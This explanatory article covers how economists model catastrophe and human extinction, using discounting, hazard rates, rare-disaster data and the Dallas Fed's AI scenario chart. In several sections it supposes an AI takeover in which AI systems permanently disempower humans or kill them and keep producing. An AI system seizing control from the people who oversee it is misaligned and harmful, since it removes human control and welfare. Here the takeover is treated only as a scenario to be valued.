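# How economists model catastrophe and human extinction, including an AI takeover

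## The parts of a growth model that a catastrophe touches

The economics of catastrophe is the study of how rare, very large losses should enter the models economists use to weigh costs and benefits over time. These losses include depressions, wars, events that kill a large share of the population, and human extinction. Much of the work on the most extreme losses grew out of research on climate change. In the 2020s, several economists applied the same tools to artificial intelligence (AI). One of their concerns is an AI takeover, in which AI systems come to make the important decisions and humans can no longer overrule them. A takeover may or may not lead to extinction.

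Most of these models come from growth theory, the branch of economics that explains why countries get richer over decades. A standard growth model has few parts, and it assumes there will always be people to enjoy what the economy produces. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, breaks that assumption.

### Output, consumption and steady growth

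Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. Economists use GDP per person as a rough measure of living standards. Consumption is the part of output that people use for their own benefit, such as food, housing and medical care. Most of the rest is investment in machines, buildings and research, which raises output later. Models of welfare track consumption because a factory benefits people only when they consume what it makes.

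Growth compounds, so at 2% a year income per person doubles in 35 years and multiplies about sevenfold in a century. Wynne and Derr (2025), in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, put growth in US GDP per person at roughly 1.9% a year since 1870, despite two world wars and the Great Depression. That rate makes the average American of 2024 about eighteen times as rich as the average American of 1870. Even after the Depression, income per person returned to its earlier trend. Economists therefore have good reason to model history as a trend with fluctuations around it, but the record contains only disasters from which the trend recovered.

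### How a planner adds up welfare

To rank one possible future against another, economists imagine a planner who adds up everyone's welfare over time. In its simplest form, with a constant population, the planner's total is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) dt, summed from today (t = 0) to infinity.

Here c(t) is consumption per person in year t. The utility function, u, converts consumption into welfare. The factor e^(−ρt) discounts welfare more the further in the future it is, and the integral adds up the discounted welfare across years.

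The rate of time preference, ρ, is the rate at which a model discounts future welfare. With ρ at 1%, welfare a century from now counts for 37% as much as the same welfare today; at 3%, it counts for 5%. Economists disagree about how to choose ρ. Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper on saving led to these models, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Others infer the rate from people's behaviour, but the results vary. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an analysis of many experiments in which adults discounted the future at an average of about 33% a year, while models of whole economies typically use about 5%.

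The other parameter, risk aversion (γ), is part of the utility function. The usual form is u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which becomes the logarithm of c when γ = 1. An extra dollar adds welfare in proportion to c^(−γ). If one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra dollar does half as much good for the richer one when γ = 1, and a quarter as much when γ = 2. The curvature of this function also makes people dislike gambles. An even chance of living on $50,000 or $200,000 a year averages $125,000, but a person with γ = 1 would accept as little as a certain $100,000 instead, and a person with γ = 2 would accept as little as $80,000.

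Because γ governs how much less an extra dollar matters to richer people, it also affects how the planner values future goods. If consumption grows at a rate g, the planner discounts a small amount of extra consumption at ρ + γg. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1 and growth of 2%, the discount rate is 3% a year, and $100 delivered in a century is worth about $5 now. A third of that rate comes from discounting future welfare itself. The rest reflects the expectation that people will be richer, so a catastrophe that ended growth would remove this part, and one that left people poorer than they are now would make it negative.

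### A yearly chance that the future stops

The formula runs to infinity as if survival were certain. The simplest fix is to add a hazard rate, δ, which is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If δ is constant, the probability that humanity still exists in year t is exp(−δt). *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) gives the same formula for individuals who face a constant death rate, and their life expectancy is one divided by that rate. A hazard rate of 0.1% a year therefore means an average of 1,000 years before the catastrophe.

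Now suppose that welfare runs at a steady level u for as long as people exist, and that extinction brings it to zero. Welfare in year t arrives only if humanity has survived, so the planner multiplies it by exp(−δt) as well as by e^(−ρt). The two factors combine into e^(−(ρ+δ)t), and the sum over all years is

W = u/(ρ + δ).

In this formula, a chance of extinction has the same effect as extra impatience. With ρ = 1% and no hazard, the future is worth u/0.01, or 100 years of present welfare. A hazard of 0.1% a year reduces that to u/0.011, or about 90.9 years. The planner would therefore value complete safety at about nine years of present welfare, even though the hazard, if it never changes, will eventually kill everyone. Time preference keeps this value low, because at a combined rate of 1.1%, two thirds of the total comes from the first hundred years, when extinction is unlikely. If ρ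 is zero, the future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare with the same hazard and an infinite amount without it.

Some risks arise only once, for example when a society decides whether to adopt a technology that might kill everyone. A one-off extinction risk of p multiplies the expected value of the future by (1 − p), whatever the rate of time preference, ρ. If ρ is 1%, a 9.1% chance of extinction today lowers that value by as much as a permanent hazard of 0.1% a year.

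These calculations measure u from a zero that means nobody is alive. Ordinary growth models don't need this zero, because adding a constant to everyone's utility doesn't change the ranking of policies if the same people live in every case. When extinction is a possible outcome, the constant determines how bad extinction is, and economists have to estimate it from what people will pay to avoid dying.

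### From an uncertain lifetime to the end of the species

Economists developed this treatment of survival for individual lives long before they applied it to humanity. In most models of saving up to the early 1960s, as Moshe Milevsky recalls in *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari*, people died at a fixed date they knew in advance. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, replaced the date with a probability of being alive at each age and weighted the utility of later consumption by that probability. According to Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury (2012), in *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality*, this gave a rigorous basis to Irving Fisher's older claim that people who may die early behave like impatient people. Mathematically, the death rate is added to the discount rate. Models of retirement still work this way.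 In *Habit Formation, Labor Supply, and the Dynamics of Retirement and Annuitization* (2026), a person with a high risk of dying works less and spends more today.

In principle, the shortcut of adding the hazard to ρ does not work when the hazard changes unpredictably or depends on what people do. Huang and colleagues studied unpredictable changes by comparing two retirees with the same odds of survival at the outset. One retiree's death rate follows a known path, while the other's moves at random as news about health comes in. Unless γ = 1, the two should start out spending at different rates, though the difference was small in their examples.

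A species also differs from a person in that births make up for deaths. Growiec and Prettner separate the risk of dying individually from the risk of dying with everyone else. In an example where people have no other reason for impatience, the first risk is 1% a year and the second is 0.1%. A purely selfish person adds the two and discounts the future at about 1.1% a year, because they don't care whether anyone else survives. A planner who cares equally about every generation discounts at only 0.1% if the population is constant, because births replace those who die individually. Someone who values descendants in proportion to the genes they share discounts at a rate between the two. In every case, the rate depends on the risk people believe they face, which may be far from the true risk.

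This leads Growiec and Prettner to the awkward conclusion that a society that comes to believe in a higher hazard grows more impatient, and so becomes less willing to invest in preventing extinction. The formula supports this for small reductions in the hazard. With ρ = 1%, cutting the hazard from 0.1% to zero adds about nine years of present welfare, while an equal cut from 1.1% to 1% adds little more than two. They make an exception for measures that people trust to lower the hazard, which is a wide exception because preventive measures are meant to do exactly that. Removing a hazard of 1.1% altogether would add 52 years.

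The best-known use of a hazard rate for humanity as a whole is in the Stern Review, the 2006 study of the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. The review agreed with Ramsey that there is no ethical ground for giving people less weight because they are born later. It discounted future welfare only because future people might never exist, and it set the rate for that risk at 0.1% a year. In symbols, ρ = 0 and δ = 0.1%, which implies a chance of extinction within a century of 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

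Stern's team chose to discount for extinction alone on ethical grounds, and they set the figure of 0.1% by judgement. They had no past extinctions of humanity to count, and they did not combine separate estimates for asteroids, epidemics and nuclear war. With ρ at zero, the figure matters a great deal, because halving it doubles the value of a steady future. Holding it constant for ever also has an odd consequence, since it leaves humanity about one chance in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years, roughly the time since farming began. Someone who gave even odds that the true hazard is zero would put that chance at one half or slightly more.

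The Review also treated the risk of extinction as something policy could not change. It used that risk as a reason to give the distant future slightly less weight, and gave emissions cuts no credit for making extinction less likely. This is defensible for an asteroid, but for a danger that people create themselves, it leaves out the most important decision, which is how much risk to take.

### Lost output, mass death and extinction

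Models often use the word "catastrophe" for three events that change different parts of the planner's sum. The differences show up once the sum counts people as well as consumption, with N(t) for the number alive in year t:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) N(t) u(c(t)) dt.

A depression or a financial collapse lowers c and leaves N roughly unchanged. If a country that produces $60,000 per person loses a fifth of its output, the average falls to $48,000. The loss in welfare depends on γ and on how quickly output recovers. Economists call a large, infrequent fall in output that most people survive a rare disaster.

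Mass death lowers N and can raise or lower c. Suppose a plague kills a fifth of the same population but leaves land, buildings and machines intact. In a textbook model where labour accounts for two thirds of production, total output falls by only about 14%, and output per survivor rises to about $64,600. In a model that tracks only GDP per person, the plague would count as an improvement. A planner who cares about average welfare would make the same mistake, but one who multiplies that average by N would count the deaths as a loss, provided that u is positive. Real plagues and wars also disrupt trade and government and could easily leave the survivors poorer, so the example shows only that income per person is a bad guide to how many people have died.

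After extinction, N is zero, so consumption per person is undefined and every later term drops out of the planner's sum. An event that killed 99% of people would be nearly as deadly, but the survivors might rebuild, and over the following centuries the planner's total could recover much of the loss. How much worse extinction is than near-extinction therefore depends on ρ, which affects how much weight the model gives to people not yet born.

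Some existential catastrophes would leave people alive. Growiec and Prettner give the example of AI systems that permanently disempower humans without killing them, but their own model covers only extinction. In the planner's sum, such an outcome might appear as a permanently low c, or as a low u for a given c if people lose things money does not measure. GDP might not reflect the catastrophe at all, because the machines could keep producing.

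### What a modeller has to choose

The modeller first has to decide what to measure. Wynne and Derr's chart of possible futures for GDP per person includes a line for extinction, but it is far from obvious what would happen to GDP in that case. The modeller then has to specify the form of the catastrophe. If people survive it, the model needs a size for the fall in output and a path for the recovery. If consumption can come arbitrarily close to zero, the utility function may assign the worst outcomes a loss so large that it outweighs everything else, and the modeller has to decide whether to believe that result. If people die, the modeller has to put a value on a life and on a future in which nobody is born.

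The model then needs a probability, which for extinction nobody can estimate from the historical record. Without one, it can't inform decisions such as whether faster growth is worth a given one-off risk, or how much consumption to give up to lower δ. The modeller must also decide whether δ stays fixed or changes as the economy grows, since new technology can create dangers as well as the means to guard against them. For an AI takeover, the modeller must also decide who consumes the output if production continues after humans have lost control of it.

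## Choosing what to measure: does GDP fall to zero?

The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the twelve regional banks of the US central bank, published the chart with the extinction line on its website on 24 June 2025. Wynne and Derr work in the bank's research department, and most of their article deals with ordinary questions, such as how many firms use AI and whether it makes their workers more productive. The chart plots US GDP per person from 1870 to 2024 and extends it to 2050 along four lines.

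### The four lines and their critics

The orange line extends the trend of 1.9% a year. In this scenario, AI keeps growth going without speeding it up, as electrification and computers did. The green line adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years. Wynne and Derr took that number from the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range of 0.3 to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.5. This boost leaves income about 3% above the old trend, or a few thousand dollars a person in 2050. The median estimate would leave it about 16% above, and the top of the range about 34%, but the chart shows neither.

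The other two lines illustrate a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses human intelligence and the economy changes rapidly and unpredictably. In the benign version, machines become able to produce everything, scarcity ends and the red line rises steeply. In the other version, the machines turn malevolent, humanity dies out and the purple line drops to zero. Wynne and Derr called both lines hypothetical, and neither comes from a model fitted to data. They saw "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either, and thought the green line more reasonable.

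The chart reached far more people than regional Fed research usually does. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, shared it, and that Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank built a note to clients around it. Reid thought the chart lacked a line for AI as "a damp squib", with negligible gains in productivity. John Thornhill, in *Who’s right about AI*, remarked that central banks rarely model the economic impact of human extinction, and joked that GDP goes to zero. The Dallas Fed article contains no calculation behind the extinction line, so calling it a model is an overstatement.

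This was the main complaint of Sean Richey, a political scientist at Georgia State University, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*. He called the extreme lines "stories with axes". They leave the trend just after 2027, and the article gives no reason for that date. He argued that a central bank should discipline popular beliefs about technology instead of illustrating them, and that the chart's real lesson is how steady growth has been for 150 years.

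Richey is right about the shape and timing of the lines, but steady growth is better evidence against the red line (abundance) than against the purple one (extinction). Growth should speed up before the economy reaches abundance, and that would appear in the data. GDP could look ordinary up to 2034 even if humans died out in 2035.

There is also a fair case for including the line at zero. Wynne and Derr noted that scientists in the field take the danger seriously enough to call for guidelines on AI development. Moneywise cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median answer was a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. These answers are only opinions, but if the chance is anywhere near that high, a chart whose lines all stay at or above the trend would mislead readers more than one with a crude line at zero. It is odder that the chart omits everything in between, such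 as a future depression or a disaster that leaves survivors.

### Output per survivor

Whatever its probability, extinction would not send GDP per person to zero in a standard model. The example of a plague that killed a fifth of the population showed output per survivor rising, and the effect gets stronger as more people die. The textbook production function is

Y = K^(1/3) L^(2/3),

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and land) and L is the number of workers. Suppose a disaster leaves all the capital intact and kills workers and everyone else in equal proportion, so that a fraction s of the population survives. Total output becomes s^(2/3) times what it was. Dividing by s gives output per survivor, which becomes s^(−1/3) times what it was.

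| Share of people who survive | Total output, compared with before | Output per survivor, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 1 times |
| 50% | 63% | 1.26 times |
| 10% | 22% | 2.2 times |
| 1% | 4.6% | 4.6 times |
| One person out of 343 million | 0.0002% | 700 times |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 ÷ 0 |

Total GDP falls to zero. GDP per person rises faster and faster as people die, then becomes undefined at the last death, because it is zero divided by zero. Setting it to zero would be arbitrary, since it was growing without bound just before.

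The last inhabitant of a country of 343 million, about the population of the United States, could not run the power stations, farms and ports alone. The absurd figure of 700 comes from the textbook function's assumption that capital can replace missing workers fairly easily. Economists measure this ease by the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 in that function. An elasticity of 0.5 gives a more believable result, but output per survivor still rises, by 20% if half the population dies and by no more than 50% however few people remain.

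For output per survivor to fall, a modeller has to assume that people produce less when they have fewer others to work with. Suppose that when a share s of the population survives, productivity is multiplied by s^η, where η measures how much each person's work depends on everyone else's. In the textbook model, output per survivor then changes by a factor of s^(η − 1/3), which approaches zero as s does if η is above one third. With η at one half, the survivors of a disaster that killed 99% of people would each produce 46% as much as before. A high η is plausible for a modern economy, in which supplying electricity takes thousands of specialists, but nobody has observed losses on this scale from which to estimate it. Even with a high η, output per survivor would only approach zero, and at extinction it would be undefined because there would be no survivors.

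AI could instead raise GDP per person. If machines do most of the production and keep expanding while people die, output rises as the population shrinks. If the machines are equally productive in both cases, the extinction line should run above the benign line until no one is left and GDP per person is undefined.

The Black Death is the closest historical comparison. Between 1347 and 1351 the plague killed between a third and a half of Europe's people but left fields, barns and ploughs intact. Workers became scarce, and England's Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level with the Statute of Labourers in 1351. But new outbreaks kept the population low, and over the following century the real wages of English labourers roughly doubled.

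In the textbook function, the wage is two thirds of output per worker, so halving the population should raise the wage by 26%. Wages in medieval England did rise, but by more than that and much more slowly than the formula implies. England was also an economy of villages that grew most of their own food, whereas a modern city that lost half its electrical engineers and lorry drivers in one winter might not get richer at all.

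### Would the output of machines count?

In the table, output is assumed to stop when the last person dies. After an AI takeover, output might continue, because robots could go on mining, building and running data centres. Whether that output would count as GDP depends on the rules statisticians use.

The System of National Accounts (SNA) is the international standard for measuring GDP. The UN Economic and Social Council adopted the resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) without a vote on 10 June 2025, two weeks before the Dallas chart. The International Monetary Fund's target is for all countries to implement the new edition in 2029–30 (Sanchez-Munez, *Implementing the updated 2025 SNA / BPM7*, 2026).

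The drafts of the new edition point to a fairly clear answer, although nobody wrote these rules with extinction in mind. The chapter on production, the United Nations' *Production account*, defines production as an activity "under the control and responsibility of an institutional unit". The unit must own the goods that result, or have a right to payment for the services. A purely natural process without human involvement or direction does not qualify, so fish farming is production but the growth of unmanaged fish stocks in international waters is not. INSEE's *Production (national accounts)*, the French statistics office's definition, has the same exclusion.

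An institutional unit is an entity that can own assets, take on debts and trade in its own right. The United Nations' draft chapter on these units, *Residence, institutional units and sectors, economic territory and residence*, recognises two main types, households and legal or social entities such as companies, charities and governments. An AI system is neither. The United Nations' draft chapter on digital products, *Digitalisation*, classifies AI as a special type of software, which makes it something that a unit owns. The chapter allows for AI programs that improve with use instead of wearing out, but not for AI programs that own assets themselves.

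GDP after a takeover therefore depends heavily on whether people survive. If they do, their companies still exist, at least on paper, and statisticians would probably keep counting those companies' output in full, even if AI systems made every decision and ignored the shareholders. If people die out, there are no households left, and no courts to hold a company to account. Any machines that kept working would then be more like wild fish, whose growth national accounts don't count as production, than farmed fish, whose growth they do. GDP would be zero however much the machines built.

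A modeller could argue instead that total GDP would stay positive after extinction. The United Nations draft defines a legal or social entity as one that "law or society" recognises independently of the people who own it, and a community of AI systems that held property, kept contracts and traded at market prices might count as a society. GDP per person would still be undefined, because the draft counts only natural persons as population and the calculation would therefore divide by zero.

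Consumption would be zero on either reading. In the SNA, households consume on their own behalf and governments on behalf of the population, while companies, apart from the central bank, only produce and invest. An economy of machines would therefore consist entirely of investment, with new capacity used only to add more capacity.

The United Nations' *Outcome of the Global Consultation on the Draft 2025 SNA* records that the drafters of the System of National Accounts (SNA) "overlooked" a recommendation to add guidance on AI to the production chapter, probably because they assumed the chapter on digital products covered it.

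### Four measures of the same extinction

GDP is a poor measure of well-being. According to the United Nations draft on production, statisticians do not compile national accounts mainly to measure it. The accounts leave out the unpaid cooking, cleaning and care that people do in their own homes, although this work contributes a great deal to well-being.

The choice of measure can reverse the appearance of a catastrophe. Suppose AI first doubles a country's output while people are still in charge, and their consumption rises by half. AI systems then take over. Output doubles again, but half the population dies and each survivor consumes half as much as people do today. Finally everyone dies, and the machines keep working. With today's levels set at 100, the four measures look like this:

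| Stage | Total GDP | GDP per person | Total human consumption | Welfare each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 100 | 100 | Starting level |
| Boom under human control | 200 | 200 | 150 | Higher |
| Takeover, half the population dead | 400 | 800 | 25 | Much lower |
| Extinction, machines still working | 0 under the SNA, or 400 and more if machine output counts | No value | 0 | 0 |

GDP per person stops being a reliable guide to living standards well before extinction, because it reaches eight times its starting level while people are dying and the survivors are getting poorer. Total human consumption is the series that behaves like the purple line, since it falls to zero and stays there. Welfare also ends at zero, though how far it has fallen can't be measured from the national accounts.

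Copying the purple line into a welfare formula would be a more serious mistake. With logarithmic utility, u(c) falls without limit as consumption per person, c, approaches zero, so a model that represents extinction as c = 0 assigns it an infinite loss. If the model instead sets population, N, to zero, the loss is limited to the value of the future that people would otherwise have had. Extinction should be represented as N = 0, because c = 0 describes people who are still alive but consume nothing.

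GDP can also fail to track prosperity while everyone is alive. The economist Philip Trammell argues that self-replicating, general-purpose robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse. Part of the difficulty is adding up unlike goods. Real consumption growth is the average growth of all goods, each weighted by its share of spending. If a good that accounts for 20% of spending doubles in quantity and nothing else changes, consumption grows by about 20%. If the good then becomes so cheap that it accounts for only 1% of spending, the next doubling adds about 1%, even if people value it just as much. After extinction nobody spends anything, so there are no spending shares to use as weights.

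### Newer scenarios without a catastrophe

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a set of scenarios for the United States based on a model that treats the economy as a collection of tasks. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can affect by 2030, how widely people use it for them, how much it raises productivity and how often it works without a person. The model converts these assumptions into paths for output, wages and unemployment.

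GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial scenario and 32.4% higher in the extreme one. The 32.4% gain is close to what the top of the Goldman Sachs range would add over a decade. In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15.4% a year, and AI affects 30% of all tasks, more than doubles productivity on them and does nine tenths of that work alone. Nearly one in five workers from office and professional jobs is unemployed. Total income from work is almost the same as it would be without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

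None of these scenarios includes a catastrophe, and the worst that happens to anyone is losing a job or taking a pay cut. Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risks first among the forces they omit, and add that any of these forces could matter in any scenario. The notes to the public version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, repeat the omission. The model also stops in 2030 and cannot produce a singularity, so it does not support either of the extreme lines on the Dallas chart. The team surveyed 10,980 American adults to compare the scenarios with public opinion. The questions covered AI's abilities, its use at work, the time it saves, its autonomy and how long displaced workers will take to find new jobs, but not AI's dangers.

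*Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact* (Santaniello and Moroz, 2026), an exercise from the same month written for the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, starts from a similar range of possibilities. It opens with a productivity boom, mass unemployment, and large corporate bets on AI that disappoint, and people survive in all three.

Leaving out extinction is reasonable in a four-year model of the labour market, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. One of them, Charles Jones, has written other models that weigh faster growth against the risk of extinction. But the omission limits what the results can support. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reported that AI could bring "an extraordinary economic boom" if the scenarios prove realistic. Anyone deciding whether to hurry towards that boom would also need a scenario that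 includes extinction and a measure that adequately accounts for it.

Expected GDP understates the harm of extinction because it counts the death of everyone only as the loss of one year's output. Suppose GDP in 2030 is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI if all goes well, and zero if everyone dies. Expected GDP is then higher with AI as long as the chance of extinction is below about 24%, but few people would accept a risk that large.

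## Modelling a catastrophe as a fall in output that people survive

The Dallas chart left out futures in which output collapses but most people survive. Economists can model such collapses better than any other catastrophe because dozens happened in the twentieth century. Their method began with a puzzle about the stock market.

### From a stock market puzzle to a yearly probability

Over the long run, shares in the large rich economies have returned about 7 percentage points a year more than short-term government bills. Investors should want some reward for holding an asset that does badly in bad times, but Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott pointed out in 1985 that consumption varies too little in ordinary years to justify a reward this large. With risk aversion (γ) at 4, the standard model gives a gap of only 0.16 points. To reach 7 points, γ would have to be about 175. A person that cautious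 would accept a certain $50,200 a year in place of an even chance of $50,000 or $200,000.

Thomas Rietz proposed a simpler answer in 1988. He kept γ at a plausible level and added a small yearly chance of a crash on the scale of the Great Depression. Investors who fear such a crash demand a high return on shares even in decades without one. Most economists doubted the argument because they thought it needed larger and more frequent crashes than those on record. Mehra and Prescott also objected that frightened people save more, which should push interest rates down. The fear of nuclear war was presumably greater before the Cuban missile crisis than after it, but real interest rates did not move as Rietz's theory predicted.

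In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006), Barro answered both objections. He argued that a nuclear war would probably make government bonds worthless too, so a greater fear of one need not make people want more bonds. To estimate the size and frequency of crashes, he looked for falls of at least 15% in real GDP per person in 35 countries over 100 years. He measured each fall over the whole episode, so France's loss of 49% between 1939 and 1944 counts once. He excluded five slumps that followed the world wars, because they mostly reflected cuts in military spending while households consumed as much as before.

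That left 60 disasters in 3,500 country-years, an average of 1.7% per country per year. Output fell by 29% on average. It fell by 31% in the United States during the Depression, and by 64% in the worst cases, Germany and Greece in the 1940s.

The 1.7% estimate is less certain than it would be if the 60 disasters were independent, because 47 of them belong to the First World War, the Depression or the Second World War. Three worldwide shocks in a century are compatible with a true rate between about 0.6% and 9% a year.

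In Barro's model, output grows along a trend with small random variations. Each year, output also has a probability λ of dropping by a fraction b, drawn at random from the 60 recorded losses. The event with hazard rate δ can happen only once, but people survive a rare disaster and can suffer another. With γ at 4, the model gives shares an extra return of 3.6 percentage points, or 5.4 points after allowing for company debt, which makes shares riskier. With γ at 3, the figure that allows for debt falls to 2.4 points. So Rietz's idea explains most of the puzzle, but only if people are quite averse to risk.

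The worst disasters account for much of this result. With γ at 4, an extra dollar is worth about 4 times as much as usual after a 29% fall in consumption, and about 60 times as much after a 64% fall. Barro calculated that producing the full 7 points would require a 1% chance of disaster each year if every disaster halved output, or a 13.9% chance if every disaster cut output by a quarter.

### What society would pay to remove disasters

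The same ingredients give a willingness to pay, w, which is the largest share of consumption that people would give up every year, for ever, to remove the disasters. To find it, the modeller works out the planner's total with the disasters, then the total without them but with consumption lower by w in every year, and solves for the w that makes the two equal. If γ = 2 and every disaster is the same size, the answer is

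w = λ × [b/(1 − b)] ÷ (ρ + g),

where ρ is time preference and g is the growth rate in normal years. With Barro's averages of 1.7% and 29%, ρ at 3% and g at 2%, w is about 14%.

This willingness to pay is high, even though the expected loss in any one year is only 0.5% of output, because output in this model never returns to its old trend. Each disaster lowers consumption in every later year, and the next disaster lowers it further. If countries immediately regained half of each loss, w would drop to about 6%. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, cite evidence that countries regain about half of their lost output on average, though not immediately.

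Published estimates are mostly higher than 14%. Barro himself estimated in 2009 that society should be willing to give up about 20% of GDP every year to remove rare disasters, but only about 1.5% to remove ordinary booms and recessions. Ian Martin's 2008 estimates of the cost of all uncertainty about consumption range from about 14% to 25%, depending on γ and ρ.

Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang (2013) inferred the risk of disasters from US economic data instead of counting historical disasters. They built a model of an economy whose capital suffers random shocks, and looked for the shocks that best explained the data on consumption, investment, output, interest rates and share returns. Martin and Pindyck report that the best fit was a shock every 1.4 years with an average loss of about 4%, and γ of about 3.1. People in this model would give up 15% of consumption to remove all losses above 10%,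 and 30% to remove all losses above 5%.

The two methods give similar estimates of how often disasters happen but different estimates of how bad they get. The curve that Pindyck and Wang fitted implies a loss of 15% or more in about 1.7% of years, the same as Barro's count. But the average loss in those years is about 19%, compared with Barro's 29%. The curve also implies that half of all output would be lost only once in 13 million years, whereas eight of Barro's 60 disasters were that large, or one for every 440 years of a country's history. Part of the gap arises because Pindyck and Wang used data from the United States, which no foreign army occupied in the twentieth century. Even so, a curve that fits small shocks well can be very wrong about large ones, which matter most in a study of catastrophe.

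### Why catastrophes cannot be valued one at a time

If removing one danger is worth 20% of consumption, removing six of them can't be worth 120%. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows how to value removing several dangers together. Its first example has two catastrophes that are certain to strike at a known future date, each of which would halve consumption. The example has only two periods, today and that date, γ is 2, and the planner doesn't discount.

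If only one catastrophe threatened, people would give up 33% of their consumption in both periods to prevent it. If both threatened, they would give up 40% to prevent just one, because they would expect to be poorer and each remaining dollar would matter more. They would give up 60% to prevent both, which is less than twice 40% because each sacrifice makes the next more painful.

If preventing either catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since 40% is more than 35%. But once people have paid to prevent one, they would give up only a third of their remaining consumption to prevent the other, which is less than it costs. The best policy is to prevent one catastrophe and accept the other, even though the two are identical.

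Starting with the worst catastrophe and working down the list can also be a mistake. In another of their examples, preventing a large catastrophe is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it. Preventing each of two smaller ones is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. Society should choose the large one if it can prevent only one, but if it can prevent any combination, it does best to prevent only the two smaller ones.

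Many minor dangers create the same problem. If preventing each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should prevent only 17 of them when γ = 2, and only six when γ = 4. The ordinary test is reliable only if γ = 1 or if the projects are small and few. Even when the test fails, a project that costs more than it is worth on its own is never worth doing as part of a package.

One of these results reverses when the danger is extinction. If people would survive a catastrophe and γ is above 1, other dangers in the background make it more valuable to remove this one. But other extinction risks make it less valuable to remove an extinction risk, because something else may end the future anyway. This is why the same small cut in the hazard added less in the constant-hazard formula when the hazard was already high. A budget that covers both kinds of danger has to account for both effects.

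### Disasters that also kill

Barro's disasters include the two world wars, but output per person does not measure deaths, whether from war or from a pandemic. The influenza of 1918–19 killed 4 to 5% of people in Europe and the United States, but Martin and Pindyck note that it had little effect on GDP.

Their 2020 paper therefore adds a second type of catastrophe, which kills a share of the population and leaves survivors' consumption unchanged. To compare the two types, they convert each death into an equivalent loss of consumption, using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. With γ at 2, a death is as bad as an 88% fall in one person's consumption. An event that kills 5% of people is then as bad as a 26% cut in everyone's consumption.

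For their lower-risk case, they assume a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills about 4% of people on average, and take the risk of economic contractions from historical data. With γ at 3, society would give up about 10% of consumption to remove pandemics and about 23% to remove contractions. About 40% of the pandemic figure arises only because the economy is also risky. If a life is valued at three times a person's lifetime consumption, instead of the seven times they assume, society would give up about half as much to remove pandemics.

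Converting deaths into an equivalent pay cut works for a pandemic because each person's chance of dying is small. Applied to extinction, the same conversion would make the death of everyone equivalent to an 88% pay cut for everyone, which is hard to take seriously. The model excludes extinction because it uses a distribution in which some fraction of the population always survives.

### What proportional losses and surviving records leave out

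The formula for w does not depend on how rich people are. A society that consumes $1,000 a person and one that consumes $100,000 would each give up 14% to remove the same disasters. This is because the model assumes that every disaster takes a proportion of consumption and that the utility function treats equal proportions alike. Multiplying everyone's consumption by 100 then changes the planner's total by the same factor with or without disasters, so the share that society would give up stays the same.

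No evidence supports this result, and it is doubtful at very low levels of consumption, where a 29% loss may mean famine. It also applies to deaths in Martin and Pindyck's model, because they assume that the value of a life rises in proportion to consumption. Such a model can't be used to find out whether a society should become more cautious as it gets richer, because its assumptions fix the answer in advance.

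The data are also biased, because a country needed a nearly continuous series of GDP estimates to enter Barro's sample, and disasters interrupt such series. There are no figures for Malaysia between 1941 and 1945, or for Greece between 1914 and 1920. The sample excludes Russia, and with it the Russian revolution and civil war. It also excludes Iraq, where output per person fell by 75% between 1987 and 1991, more than in any of the 60 cases.

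Barro estimated that looking only at periods without disasters would raise measured growth by about half a percentage point a year and the extra return on shares by 0.4 points, effects he considered moderate. Economists have since expanded the data. *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursua, 2011) used long-run figures for consumption in 28 countries and GDP in 40.

Adding more countries helps with disasters that interrupted the statistics, but no national series can include a disaster that left nobody to compile it. The largest loss in any such data set is therefore one that a society survived. The 60 cases provide considerable evidence about losses between 15% and 64%. For losses near 100%, a modeller has to extend the curve beyond the data, and the shape of that extension can determine the whole result.

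### A slump caused by AI without a takeover

AI could also lower output gradually while people stay in charge. In *Robots Are Us* (2015), Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs model an economy in which smart machines replace workers and, under some conditions, better technology makes the country poorer.

In their model, programmers write code, and technical progress makes the code last longer. At first this raises the demand for programmers, but as old code piles up, firms need less new code and wages fall. Young people save out of their wages, so they save less when wages fall, and the country ends up with plenty of software but too little capital.

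Barro's method could easily miss such a slump, which builds up gradually and doesn't start with a crash or war. The slump also needs a different remedy, because it isn't a random event that people can buy protection against. In the model, governments can prevent the slump by redistributing income between generations and between workers with different skills, although cruder measures, such as forcing firms to share their code, can make it worse.

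## When consumption can approach zero: the dismal theorem

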